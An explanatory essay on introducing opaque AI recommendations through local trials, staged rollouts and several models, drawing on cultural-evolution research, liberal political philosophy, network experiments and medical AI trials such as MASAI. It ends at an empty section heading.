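# Adopting AI recommendations in stages, locally and from several models

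## Why make reliance on AI resemble cultural evolution?

An opaque recommendation is advice whose reasons the people who follow it cannot check or understand. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can give a lot of it. A model may find a pattern in more data than anyone could read in a lifetime, and its answer may not follow any short rule that a person could learn. The advice can still be good, but people can judge it only by its results, which takes time and something to compare them with.

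Traditions pose the same difficulty, since many work although the people who keep them cannot say why. Part of the reason to trust them is that different groups did things differently and the worse ways tended to die out. A new AI recommendation has not gone through this process, and a whole country can adopt it within weeks. To partly make up for this, several proposals would have people try a recommendation in a few places first, extend it in steps, consult more than one model and keep older methods in use.

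### Variation, transmission and selection

Cultural evolution is change in a population's practices through variation, transmission and selection. *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes it by these three properties, which it shares with the evolution of species. Variation means that different practices exist side by side, as when one village sows before the rains and the next one after. Transmission means that people learn a practice from others, by watching or being taught, and some of it may get lost when the learner sees badly or only half understands. Selection means that practices with better results survive or find more imitators than others. *Machine culture* uses "selection" more broadly, for any uneven adoption, whether caused by usefulness, popularity or fit with existing habits.

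None of this requires anyone to know why a practice works. *The Secret of Our Success* (2016), by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, gives the well-known example of bitter cassava, an Amazonian root crop containing compounds that release cyanide. The Tukanoans of Colombia scrape and grate the roots, wash the pulp to separate fibre, starch and liquid, boil the liquid into a drink, and leave the fibre and starch for two more days before baking them. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate sickness, but it would leave enough cyanide to damage the nerves and thyroid over years. A cook who tried skipping the other steps would therefore notice the work she saved but not the harm. When the Portuguese took cassava to West Africa in the seventeenth century, they did not bring the processing methods, and chronic cyanide poisoning became a lasting problem there. Scholars dispute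 Henrich's interpretation because the Tukanoans know that the raw root is poisonous, and cooks may have reasoned their way to more of the procedure than he allows.

Maize preparation is a documented case of people following a useful practice without understanding it. Henrich (2023), in *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human*, describes traditional recipes in the Americas that add wood ash to corn meal. The ash is alkaline and releases niacin, a vitamin that the body cannot otherwise get from the grain, preventing the deficiency disease pellagra. Cooks told interviewers that the ash was just their custom and was not necessary. Europeans and North Americans adopted maize without the treatment. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of *The Secret of Our Success* attributes three million cases of deficiency disease and up to a hundred thousand deaths in the United States to this omission, and dates the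 scientific explanation to 1937. Because the interviews were with present-day cooks, they cannot establish whether anyone understood the ash's effect when the practice began.

### What survival is evidence of

A practice that has lasted for centuries did not ruin the people who followed it, at least under the conditions they met. Where neighbours tried alternatives and gave them up, its survival also shows that it did better than those alternatives on whatever determined which groups lasted and whom people copied.

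Customs need not have survived because they served anyone's welfare. A custom of early marriage and many children can spread because the groups that keep it outgrow their neighbours, even if it harms the women who live under it. Other customs last because they are easy to remember or because powerful people profit from them. Henrich, who thinks highly of inherited know-how, still warns that well-adapted habits of learning can produce "all manner of maladaptive practices". One reason is that learners cannot tell which of a successful person's habits explain the success. Someone who wants to play basketball like a star may copy his diet and his pre-game prayer along with his training. Chance also plays a part, and failed groups leave few records, so the surviving customs look more reliable than the process that produced them.

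Survival also says little about new conditions. A sowing date that suited the rainfall of 1850 may be wrong for the rainfall of 2030.

Anyone who wants to give AI advice a comparable history should therefore not copy cultural evolution too closely. Blind selection favors whatever happens to spread, but people who plan a trial can choose what to measure, including health, debt and soil condition as well as the harvest. In that respect, a planned trial can provide better evidence than a long tradition.

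### Fifty districts and one schedule

Suppose an AI system recommends a new planting and irrigation schedule to 50 farming districts, for reasons nobody can follow. Until now, each district has used its own schedule, which farmers inherited and adjusted over generations. Some sow early and flood the fields once, while others sow late and water little and often. The new schedule may well be better than all of them, and all 50 districts adopt it in the same spring.

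Suppose each district harvests 100 units in an ordinary year. In the first summer under the new watering schedule, the weather is good enough that the old schedules would have produced 112 units, but the new schedule reduces the harvest by 8 units. Every district harvests 104, and the farmers compare that with last year's 100 and conclude that the advice works. If 25 districts had kept their old schedules, they would have harvested 112 while their neighbours harvested 104, and the farmers could have seen the loss. Real districts differ in soil and luck, so the gap would be less clear. A good harvest wouldn't prove that the advice works either, because the new schedule could slowly bring salt up into the fields while the first ten harvests might all be fine.

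A long-standing tradition had five things that the schedule lacks, and someone has suggested a measure to address each gap.

| What a tested tradition had | What happens if all 50 districts adopt at once | Measure meant to supply it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Many variants | Up to 50 schedules become one | Several different advising models; freedom for districts to adapt the advice |
| Separate trials | Every district runs the same trial in the same weather | Local trials, in which one place adopts the recommendation while comparable places do without it; in federations, experiments by single states |
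| Results before wide spread | The spread comes first | A staged rollout, which extends the recommendation in steps, each conditional on the results so far |
| Copying of success | No district has a more successful neighbour to copy | Published results, set against a comparison group of districts that do not yet follow the advice |
| Surviving rivals | Farmers lose the seed, the ditches and the skill for the old schedules | Retained alternatives: working practices without AI that some districts keep in use |

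The analogy with cultural evolution is loose in places. Selection among communities is slow, and the old schedules were tested by generations of droughts, while a local trial may last only three seasons. Running trials in 50 places also doesn't keep them separate if those places are in close contact. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) point out in *What Makes Us Smart?* that in a closely connected population, an inferior solution can spread and improve so fast that the crude first versions of a better one never catch up.

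Copying depends on people recognising success. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) combined a simulation with an experiment in which people passed on what they had learned. Strategies discovered by a machine could last in human groups if people could learn them, teach them and recognise their advantage. Farmers can easily learn a list of dates, but its advantage is harder to recognise. If a schedule adds 3 per cent to the harvest in a valley where weather moves the harvest by 15 per cent, a farmer cannot see the gain from his own fields, so a comparison group is there to make it visible.

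### Where the reasoning comes from

The idea behind the table is much older than AI. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that, because people are fallible, a society needs different "experiments of living" and should judge each by how it works in practice, as long as nobody harms others. He accepted customs as evidence of what experience had taught the people who formed them, but cautioned that their experience may have been too narrow, that they may have misread it, and that what suited them may not suit someone in other circumstances. The same cautions apply to a model trained on past harvests. Its data may cover few dry years, it may have picked up a coincidental pattern, and district 37 may have different soil.

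The economist Friedrich Hayek emphasized knowledge that nobody possesses as a whole. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), he argued that tools, habits and institutions carry the results of long trial and error, and that people benefit from them without knowing what those results were. He also argued that a government has to change the rules it enforces for everybody at once, but when people follow a rule voluntarily, some can depart from it, so groups with partly different rules exist at the same time and the more effective rules can prevail. By this argument, an order to all 50 districts removes the means of finding out whether the order was good, even if the schedule is excellent. Hayek's argument leaves open, though, whether the rules that prevail are good for the people who live by them.

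In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) and *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Karl Popper argued for "piecemeal social engineering" over the redesign of a whole society. The piecemeal reformer changes one institution at a time, compares the results with what he expected and watches for side effects. He avoids reforms so large and complex that he couldn't tell which cause had which effect. This is close to a staged rollout and doesn't require rival communities, but it does require an expectation to test. An opaque recommendation gives the reformer a prediction ("yields will rise") but no explanation, so if the result is disappointing, he knows that something is wrong but not what to change.

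Robert Nozick came nearest to the present problem in the tenth chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he distinguished two ways to find the best kind of society. With a design device, people think out one pattern and build everything on it. With a filter device, they start from many candidates and eliminate the ones that fail, so the outcome depends on how the filter works and which candidates enter it. Nozick preferred filters mainly because people generally need to know less to build a good filter than to construct the right answer from nothing. They can reject what fails without being able to describe what would succeed. Designers are still needed to think up the candidates, but Nozick denied that thinking could replace the trial. Ideas must be tried out, he wrote, "and not merely simulated on a computer". He also made an early argument for retaining alternatives when he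 added that communities with records and memories can go back to an option they once rejected if conditions change, which biological evolution cannot easily do.

In these terms the AI's schedule is a product of design. *Light Will be Thrown* (2016), an essay on the science of cultural evolution, argues that intelligent guidance improves the variants on offer but does not guarantee that they will last, so guided variation still needs selection afterwards. This answers the objection that a sufficiently able designer needs no filter. The answer seems right, but it leaves open how much selection is needed and where it has to happen. Brinkmann and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, reached a superhuman level after three days and 4.9 million games against itself. Its trial and error took place inside the computer, and the results held outside because the rules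 of Go are the same in both places. No one knows all the rules that govern a river valley, and if a simulation leaves out salt, a schedule that ruins the soil will pass the test. The amount of field testing a recommendation needs therefore depends on how closely the tests before its release matched the fields, which outsiders may have trouble judging when the advice is opaque.

Nozick's own filter was emigration. People leave communities they dislike, and bad communities empty. In *The framework for utopia*, the philosopher Ralf Bader doubts that this carries over to real life. In Nozick's model, worlds are isolated from one another and people can switch between them very easily. Actual communities affect each other, and leaving is hard, so a community may be stable only because its members are unable to go. Both points hold for the districts. If district 12 takes more water under the new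 schedule, district 13 downstream gets less, and its poor harvest is not evidence about the old schedule it kept. And a district that has sold its old pumps may keep the new schedule for that reason alone.

William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) extends the argument to AI, but is about values. He wants a "morally exploratory" world that keeps its options open. He warns against value lock-in, which, as Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* reports, he defines as an event that makes a single value system, or set of them, persist for an extremely long time. He gives the example of a dominant AI that carries out a fixed set of rules. Among other remedies, he proposes charter cities (cities with their own laws) for almost any social structure one can imagine, so that people could test which of them makes the best society.

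Quillette's *the problem with longtermism* (2022) objects to using cities where people live as laboratories. Farmers in a trial district could make the same objection, since their own harvests are at stake. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* objects that MacAskill talks of cultural evolution but neglects the institutions that generate diversity and do the selecting. The 50 districts need such institutions too, because someone has to keep the trial districts apart from the others, count the harvests honestly and have the authority to stop the trial.

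### Who proposes this for AI

Mill, Hayek, Popper and Nozick supply reasoning but say nothing about AI advice. MacAskill writes about AI, but his experiments are for moral and political ideas. Brinkmann and colleagues and a group around Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind come closest to the measures in the table, though neither group proposes all of them.

*Machine culture*, which mainly offers a framework for research, argues that intelligent machines now affect all three processes: they generate new practices, pass on existing ones and influence which ones people see and adopt. Its clearest example is Go. The quality of professional players' decisions hardly improved between 1950 and 2016, then rose suddenly after the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. Players went on to develop moves that differed from both older human moves and the program's. This is a reason to let machine discoveries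 into human culture, but Go is a game in which each match has a clear winner and a bad idea loses one match.

Brinkmann and colleagues also worry that market forces may leave the world with a few monolithic models. They see the opposite danger in models so personalised that people no longer share a picture of the world, and they call for research into how much diversity is healthy. Near the end they suggest "engineering this evolutionary process", with companies, cities and nation states as the units of selection, to support human survival and agency. The suggestion is a few lines long and gives no procedure for running a trial, making a comparison or deciding to stop.

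In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) make more concrete proposals. They reject the assumption that rational people would, under ideal conditions, converge on a single ethics, and they compare society to a patchwork quilt whose pieces hold together without matching. They propose that AI systems take account of their local context, that communities shape the norms of the systems they use, that those norms adapt to continual feedback, and that many overlapping bodies, from users and app developers to regulators, share authority over them. They support this partly with research on practices like the cassava treatment. People who depend on inherited knowledge without seeing how it works often cannot tell an important rule from a silly one.

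This would supply variants and separate centres of decision. But Leibo and colleagues aim to help communities that disagree live together without violence, not to find out whose advice works best. Their view even makes finding out harder in one respect, because they hold that standards of evidence are also norms and differ between communities. Fifty districts can learn from one another's harvests only if they agree on what to count and what would persuade them. If Leibo and colleagues are right, the districts will have to negotiate that agreement before they plant.

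## How separate must communities be for selection to work?

Even if the 50 districts agree on what to count, they still have to decide how closely to follow one another while the harvests come in. If every district copies last year's best schedule, there will soon be little left to compare, but if they all ignore one another, a good schedule won't spread. The right amount of separation depends on how selection is supposed to happen. A bad practice can disappear because the communities that follow it die out, because they copy more successful neighbours, or because somebody compares results on purpose, and these processes take very different amounts of time.

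### From lost wars to planned comparisons

In 1995, Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson studied how communities die out, using records of clans in New Guinea. A clan there typically ended when it lost a war and most of its members scattered to relatives in other clans, as Turchin recounts in *The New Guinea Puzzle*. The share of clans that ended within a 25-year generation ranged from 1.6 to 31.3 per cent across ethnic groups, with a median of 16.7 per cent. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson concluded that a practice that helps groups survive would need many centuries to spread this way.

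The standard logistic growth rule gives a rough estimate of how long a practice takes to spread. Under this rule, the share p of communities that follow the practice grows each year by s × p × (1 − p), where s is the practice's advantage per year. Growth is fastest when half the communities have the practice and slow when few or nearly all do. To go from 1 to 99 per cent of communities, the odds p/(1 − p) must rise from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801. This takes ln(9,801)/s, or about 9.2/s years, which is 184 years for a practice with s = 0.05 and 18 years for one with s = 0.5.

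If only clans without a useful practice die out, and clans with it replace them, the median extinction rate corresponds to an s of about 0.007, and the practice takes about 1,260 years to spread. It takes about 610 years at the highest rate and more than 14,000 at the lowest. Assuming that only clans without the practice die out is generous, because clans with good customs also lose wars, which slows the spread. Turchin also points out that although New Guinea's clans often died out, whole cultural groups rarely did.

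Selection between communities can work through copying, without any community failing. In *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population*, Boyd and Richerson (2002) modelled people who live in separate groups and imitate those who do better than themselves. Norms that benefit a whole group could spread rapidly under conditions they consider plausible, since members of a struggling group can copy a group that is visibly doing better. Collins, in *Boyd and Richerson’s group selection*, asks why such a norm would then spread inside the group that copies it, unless it also benefits the individuals who follow it. Many norms do benefit individuals once enough neighbours follow them, so imitation only has to win the norm that many followers. A shared rota for opening the sluices is one example. A list of planting dates is simpler, because one farm can use it whatever the neighbours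 do.

Copying works faster when people can see the advantage more clearly. Suppose again that a schedule adds 3 units to a harvest of 100, while local weather and luck move each district's harvest by about 15 (one standard deviation). Every year, each of 50 districts compares its harvest with that of another district picked at random, and adopts the other's schedule if the other did better. When their schedules differ, the district with the better one has the larger harvest only 56 times in 100. This makes s about 0.11, and the better schedule needs roughly 70 years to spread from one district to 49. If it starts in a single district, a few bad seasons will wipe it out about four times in five. If it starts in five, it will die out about one time in three.

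A planned comparison gives more information from the same harvests. If 25 districts follow the new schedule and 25 keep their old ones, much of the luck averages out within each half. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is about 4 units after one season and 1.5 after eight, so a true gain of 3 units would be twice the standard error after eight seasons. This assumes that each district's luck is independent of its neighbours' and of its own luck the year before. Weather shared by all 50 districts cancels out. However, both halves must keep to their schedules for all eight seasons, and districts that can see each other's fields may not want to.

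### Why contact both helps and hurts

Copying and comparison both require contact between communities. People can't adopt a practice they have never heard of, and a skill that only a few people in one village still practise can be lost when they die. But copying also makes communities more alike, and the alternatives they give up may have been worth keeping.

David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated how links between people affect their search for solutions in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007). Each simulated person copied the most successful person they were linked to if that person was doing better, and otherwise tried a small change to their own solution. Dense links did no harm when a problem had one best solution and every step towards it was an improvement. But when a problem had many middling solutions that any small change would make worse, densely linked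 populations did better at first and then got stuck, while sparsely linked ones improved more slowly and ended with better solutions.

Derex and Boyd tested a related idea on people in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (2016). They put 144 students in Montpellier into 24 groups of six and asked each student to develop a remedy against a virtual virus over 72 rounds. A remedy combined three ingredients, and students saw its score at the end of the round. Two of the 56 possible starting remedies unlocked a new ingredient, A1 or B1, and each opened a path to better ingredients (A2 and A3, or B2 and B3). To get further, students had to mix A3 with B3, so a group needed people on both paths.

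In 12 of the groups, every player saw the other five players' remedies after each round. The other 12 groups were each split into three pairs, and for the first 36 rounds these players saw only their partner's remedies. After that, individual players moved to another pair for three rounds and then returned to their own, until everyone had made one visit.

The fully connected groups did better at first. Players adopted a new ingredient within two rounds of its discovery in almost 70 per cent of cases, and these groups reached their best remedy after 35 rounds on average. Half of them found A3 and a third found B3, but none found both. Seven of the 12 partly connected groups found both, and all seven later combined them. But separation didn't guarantee variety. In three of the five groups that failed, all the pairs happened to choose the same path, and in the other two, pairs on different paths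 converged once the visits began.

Seven groups against none is unlikely to be luck, but Derex and Boyd designed the task so that the best remedies needed both paths. Their result therefore shows what separation can do when progress depends on combining different lines of work, but not how often progress depends on this. They also discuss an experiment by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts (2012) with the opposite result, in which players searched a map for the most rewarding spot and the better-connected groups did better. Derex and Boyd's explanation is that players on the map could leave a poor area in a single jump, while their own players could reach the later ingredients only through the earlier ones.

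Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018), in *Divide and conquer*, varied this dependence on combination in a simulation. They divided 600 simulated people into 1, 5, 10 or 60 equal groups. People invented things, learned from members of their own group with occasional errors, and sometimes visited another group. In one version, people could improve an item without knowing any others. A single undivided population did best there because more people saw each invention and fewer inventions were lost. In the other versions, improving a complex item required knowing a range of other items. Five groups did best in a version where an item at the fifth level of complexity required at least eight items, and ten groups did best where it required at least 13. The 60 groups had only ten people each, too few to retain anything complex. When Derex and colleagues raised the chance of a visit from 1 to 10 per cent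 per step, the groups became alike and lost most of the benefit of separation.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is thinner. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture in animals, humans and machines*, a review, gives the example of the BaYaka, hunter-gatherers who live in separate camps with intermittent exchange. They use 32 medicinal plants, and no individual studied knew all of them. This fits the idea that scattered groups can hold more knowledge than any one member, but it doesn't test whether more contact would have led to more or fewer remedies. *Social network architecture and the tempo of cumulative cultural evolution* (2021) reports simulations in which the best pattern of links depended on population size, density of contact and how knowledge spread. The best pattern under some conditions was the worst under others, and chance mattered as much as the pattern.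 So this work doesn't show how many groups 50 farming districts should form.

In these studies, the players or simulated people could see how good a solution was, which no one can tell from a single harvest. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modeled this harder case in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010). His simulated researchers choose between two treatments, try the one they think is better, share the results with those they are linked to, and revise their beliefs. If everyone sees every result, an unlucky run early on can persuade all of them to drop the better treatment at once, and then nobody produces the data that would correct the mistake. With fewer links, fewer researchers see the unlucky results, and some keep trying the treatment for longer. The group takes more time to agree but is more often right. Zollman's historical example is the theory that bacteria cause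 stomach ulcers. Most physicians abandoned it after a large study in 1954 found no bacteria, and it returned only in the 1980s.

Diversity helps when it lasts long enough to produce evidence and then ends. Zollman found that strong initial opinions can have the same effect as having few links between people, because stubborn people keep trying what others have given up. A population with both may take a very long time to settle on anything.

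Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor replied in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). They reran the model with other parameter values and found that fewer links helped only in a narrow range, where learning is hard because there are few researchers, each gathers little data per round, and the two treatments are nearly equal. Outside that range, full communication was just as accurate and faster. The districts meet some of these conditions, since the gain is small and each district has only one harvest a year. But 50 districts is a fairly large number of researchers, and together they could collect enough data to make separation less important.

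### Light and heavy use of AI

AI advice creates another kind of contact, because communities that never meet may consult the same system. In *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) modelled how this could affect a population's skills over many rounds of learning. They distinguish light use, where people ask AI for suggestions but do most of the work themselves, from heavy use, where people let AI produce most of the result. They call these "complement" and "substitute" use.

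In each round, everyone finds the most skilled person within reach and tries to learn from him. If his skill is z_best, a learner's new skill z′ is a random draw:

z′ ~ Gumbel(z_best − α, β)

The Gumbel distribution is a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. Statisticians use it for the highest of many values, and here it represents the best of a learner's several attempts. The typical error, α, is how far below the person they copied a learner most often lands, and β sets how widely learners scatter. Most learners end up worse than the person they copied. All progress comes from the few in the upper tail who surpass that person, because the next round of learners copies the best of them.

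Zhong and colleagues assume that AI lowers both numbers. It helps people make fewer mistakes, and it makes their results more alike. In their main comparison, light use cuts α by 20 per cent and β by 5 per cent, while heavy use cuts both by half. They build on a model by Henrich (2004), in which skill in a population of N learners rises each round by roughly

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The second term is how far the luckiest of N learners lands above the typical one. The table applies the two formulas to the starting values in the supplement (α = 1, β = 0.5, N = 1,000) for populations where everyone uses AI the same way.

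| Use of AI | α | β | Average learner, compared with the person copied | Rise in skill per round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.71 | 2.74 |
| Light | 0.8 | 0.475 | −0.53 | 2.76 |
| Heavy | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.36 | 1.37 |

A heavy user does better on average than anyone else who learns from the same model. But a population of heavy users improves only half as fast, because few of its members become much better than their model.

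Zhong and colleagues simulated one population that began with 10 per cent light users and another that began with 10 per cent heavy users, 100 times each. The population with heavy users had the higher median skill at first, but the one with light users overtook it after 18 generations. A generation in the model is one round of learning, so 18 generations could be 18 seasons or several centuries, depending on the skill.

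In the model's calculations for a fully mixed population, heavy AI use was the only habit that survived. People in the model meet others at random and tend to adopt the AI habits of those with more skill. Everyone also learns from the same best person, whatever that person's AI habits. A heavy user therefore gets the benefit of a higher average skill himself, while the whole population shares the loss from the narrower spread. Most of the outstanding individuals are still light users or people without AI, and heavy users learn from them too.

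Zhong and colleagues divided 1,000 people into three equal groups, one without AI, one with a few light users and one with a few heavy users. People learned skills only within their own group. When copying AI habits, they looked only at their own group with a set probability, and otherwise at anyone. In the run shown in the paper, this probability was 0.85, so only about one meeting in ten crossed a boundary. Light use took hold in its own group, that group pulled ahead, and members of the other groups copied its habits until light use dominated everywhere. In a sweep over many settings, with 100 runs of each, light use spread through the population only above about 0.9. With weaker boundaries, it sometimes rose for a while before heavy use displaced it. Light use could spread at 0.85 in the earlier run because that run and the sweep used different assumptions about the effects of AI.

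These thresholds depend on the chosen numbers, and Zhong and colleagues say they selected settings in which light use can be better for a group in the long run. If light use narrowed the spread by 6 per cent instead of 5, a population without AI would improve faster than either kind of user. In the runs with groups, light use narrows the spread by 40 or 50 per cent, and at starting values like those in the table, the growth formula would again put a population without AI ahead. Light use beats heavy use in those runs, but that does not make it the best choice. The paper's printed settings for the 0.85 run give light and heavy use the same reduction in error, which would remove heavy use's advantage for the individual and is probably a misprint. The supplement also claims that large populations favour heavy use, but its own inequality implies the opposite, since the rare outstanding learner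 matters more when there are more learners.

The model is also limited to one general AI system with a fixed effect. The system helps people copy what the best person already knows but never discovers anything itself, whereas AlphaGo made discoveries in Go. Skills don't pass between groups, so the model includes the main drawback of contact but omits the benefit that Derex and Boyd measured. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that Henrich's model lacks strong empirical validation, and that support for their own assumption about spread comes from one-off experiments and observational data rather than studies that follow learners over time. They have no field data. They also mention that people working with AI might go through rounds of learning faster, and so reach a high level before progress slows.

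The mechanism is believable, but it applies only where people improve a skill by trying different things and a tool raises the average result while making results more alike. Zhong and colleagues expect it to be less important in fields like advanced mathematics, where novices tend to make the same errors and reducing error matters more than variety.

### How much distance the districts need

A district that follows the AI's schedule exactly is a heavy user in this sense, and one that shifts the dates to suit its own soil is a light user. The heavy user may well have the better harvest next summer, but the light user gives the other districts something new to learn from. Each district would therefore rather have its neighbours do the experimenting.

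We can use the growth rule to estimate how slowly adoption should spread. Suppose the salt damage first shows after ten harvests. If early yields look so good that s = 1, the schedule spreads from one district to 49 in about eight years, before anyone has seen the salt. To keep half the districts on their old schedules until year ten, s must stay below about 0.39. So the districts must be separate enough for a harm to become visible before the practice that causes it has spread everywhere. Nobody knows the delay in advance, but agronomists can often name the slow harms to watch for and estimate roughly how long they take to appear.

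Communities can share all their information and still adopt a recommendation slowly. Full communication does harm in Zollman's model because everyone acts on the latest results at once. If 25 districts commit to the new schedule for eight seasons and 25 to their old ones, they can publish every harvest and visit each other's fields, and there will still be two groups to compare. The districts have to keep to their schedules even if one group does visibly worse one summer, except in cases of serious harm.

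If the aim is to find better schedules over several decades, rather than to test one, the partly connected groups are the more useful guide. This assumes that good farming depends on combining practices, such as one valley's sowing dates with another's way of running the ditches. The 50 districts might form five clusters of ten that share everything internally and exchange visitors with other clusters every few years. This arrangement would give weaker evidence about any single schedule, because districts that copy one another freely end up farming alike and making the same mistakes. Five such clusters therefore provide something closer to five trials than to 50.

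Neither arrangement works if the advice changes for everybody at once. If the developer updates the AI and all 50 districts receive new dates the next morning, the clusters switch together however rarely their farmers meet. Districts in a trial therefore need to keep the version of the advice they started with until the trial ends.

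## How does a staged rollout of AI advice work?

Once the version of the advice is fixed, the districts can begin a staged rollout. The first steps involve no farmers and cost little, but they can't show how the schedule affects a real harvest.

### Before anyone follows the advice

Developers usually begin by giving the system old records without the outcomes and comparing its answers with what happened. This is a good test for mammograms, because a hospital knows years later which women had cancer. It is a weaker test for a planting schedule, because the records contain only harvests grown under the old schedules. The districts can check whether the model predicts those harvests correctly, including in dry years that its developers kept out of the training data. But a model could pass this test and still be wrong about planting dates that no farmer has used.

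Much of the evidence on medical AI comes from such tests. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (2026) notes that large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) match general physicians on written tests and with simulated patients, but that researchers usually evaluate them retrospectively.

The next step is silent running, in which the system's advice on live cases is recorded but not acted on. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built this into AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o model to check clinicians' notes for mistakes during a visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) calls it "shadow mode". The tool checked each visit and stored its warnings without showing them, so Penda could count how often clinicians without the tool did things it would have flagged.

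In the districts, silent running could reveal that the model changes its planting dates every week for no good reason, or that its schedule needs more water than the canal carries. It couldn't show whether the dates are good, because a schedule has no result until someone plants by it. A diagnosis, by contrast, often turns out right or wrong whatever the doctor did about it.

A silent phase can also put patients' lives at risk, because clinicians don't see the tool's warnings. One patient in the Penda study, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, died after seeing a clinician who did not have AI Consult. The tool had raised several red alerts in the background, recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs. Reviewers concluded that these alerts might have prevented the lapse in care if the clinician had seen and followed them. Organisers can reduce this risk by keeping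 the silent phase short, or by having someone read the most serious warnings as they arrive.

### Five waves of ten districts

After that, a few districts start a local trial. They should be chosen by lottery, because districts that volunteer may have better soil or more motivated farmers, and would then harvest more whatever they planted.

The stepped-wedge design extends such a trial to everyone. All districts start on their old schedules, and at regular intervals another randomly chosen group switches to the new one, until all have switched. The design is named for the staircase that the switched groups form on a chart with a row for each group and a column for each season. The Gambia introduced hepatitis B vaccination this way in the 1980s. The design suits organisers who can't reach everyone at once, since they lose little by choosing the order at random.

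Suppose ten districts switch to the new schedule each spring. As before, local weather and luck move each district's harvest by about 15 units, independently across districts and years. Long records show what each district usually harvests. The table gives the standard error of the difference between districts on the new and old schedules.

| Season | On the new schedule | On the old schedules | Standard error, this season | Standard error, all seasons so far |
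| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 20 | 30 | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 30 | 20 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 40 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 50 | 0 | no comparison | 2.4 |

From the fifth spring, no districts are left to serve as a comparison group. By then the standard error is 2.4 units, so the districts still can't tell a true gain of 3 units from luck. If each wave lasted three seasons, the standard error would fall to 1.4 and they could detect the gain, but the last ten districts would have to wait twelve seasons. An equal split of 25 and 25 could detect it in eight seasons, because 50 harvests give a more precise comparison when split evenly than when split 10 and 40.

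Large losses show up sooner. If the schedule reduces each district's harvest by 8 units, the loss is 2.4 times the standard error after two seasons, when only 20 districts are using it. By then those districts have lost about 240 units in total, compared with 800 if all 50 had switched in the first spring.

The organisers can also use the waves to see whether the effect changes with practice. In the fourth season, the first ten districts have three years' experience with the schedule and the newest ten have none, so the organisers can compare each group with the ten that are still waiting. From the fifth season on, no district uses the old schedules, so they can only compare early adopters with late ones.

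Simple before-and-after comparisons are misleading in a staged rollout. More districts follow the schedule in later years than in earlier ones, so a run of good summers near the end would make the schedule look better than it is. The organisers therefore have to compare districts within the same season, which they can do only while some districts have not yet started following it.

### When to stop and how to go back

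The organisers should write their stopping rules before the first planting, because they will later have money and reputations at stake. One rule might be to pause if the new schedule trails the old ones by more than twice the standard error. If the true loss is 8 units, this rule has about a 30% chance of pausing the rollout after the first season, and about a 67% chance of doing so by the end of the second.

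Checking every year also raises the risk of being misled by chance. A schedule with no effect has about a 5 per cent chance of looking clearly good or clearly bad at a single check, but about a 12 per cent chance of doing so in at least one of four yearly checks. Statisticians therefore usually ask for stronger evidence at the early checks. But nobody should wait for average results before responding to grave harm, such as wells turning salty in a trial district.

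The rules also have to cover unclear results, which will be the most common. If the second wave may start only once the first has shown a gain of 3 units, it will have to wait about 13 seasons. A plan with yearly waves therefore has to continue unless there is evidence of harm. This protects the districts against a very bad schedule but may well give all of them a useless one. Which rule is better depends partly on how much benefit districts would miss while they wait.

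Stopping a rollout helps only if the earlier practice can be resumed. A software company can restore an earlier version of a model within a day, but a district has to wait for the next planting, and it must have kept what it needs to follow the old schedule.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The Swedish MASAI trial compared AI-supported breast screening with the standard method, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. From April 2021 to December 2022, the organisers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one method or the other, rather than introducing AI in waves. In the AI group, a program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also marked suspicious spots, which radiologists could inspect,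 so its advice was only partly opaque.

The researchers published their early safety results first. The ASCO Post's *Randomized trial shows AI supported mammography improves sensitivity* reports that the AI method reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent and found 29 per cent more cancers without raising the rate of false positives. This was encouraging, but finding more tumours doesn't help patients if the extra ones would never have caused trouble. The main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are cancers missed by screening and diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

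Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues reported that outcome in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* in January 2026, three years after the last woman joined. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 women against 93. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the AI method if it raised the rate by no more than 20 per cent, and the top of the interval is just below that limit. This supports the claim that the AI method misses at most slightly more cancers than two radiologists do. It doesn't establish the 12 per cent reduction in AusDoc's headline, because a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

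Screening with AI caught 80.5 per cent of the cancers that came to light, against 73.8 per cent without it. Most of this improvement comes from extra detections, which could include harmless tumours. However, Gommers and colleagues found the improvement for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. This makes harmless tumours a less likely explanation.

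Adopting the method based on the early results would have turned out well, but any screening programme that did so would have acted before anyone knew whether the method missed more cancers.

### The clinics in Nairobi

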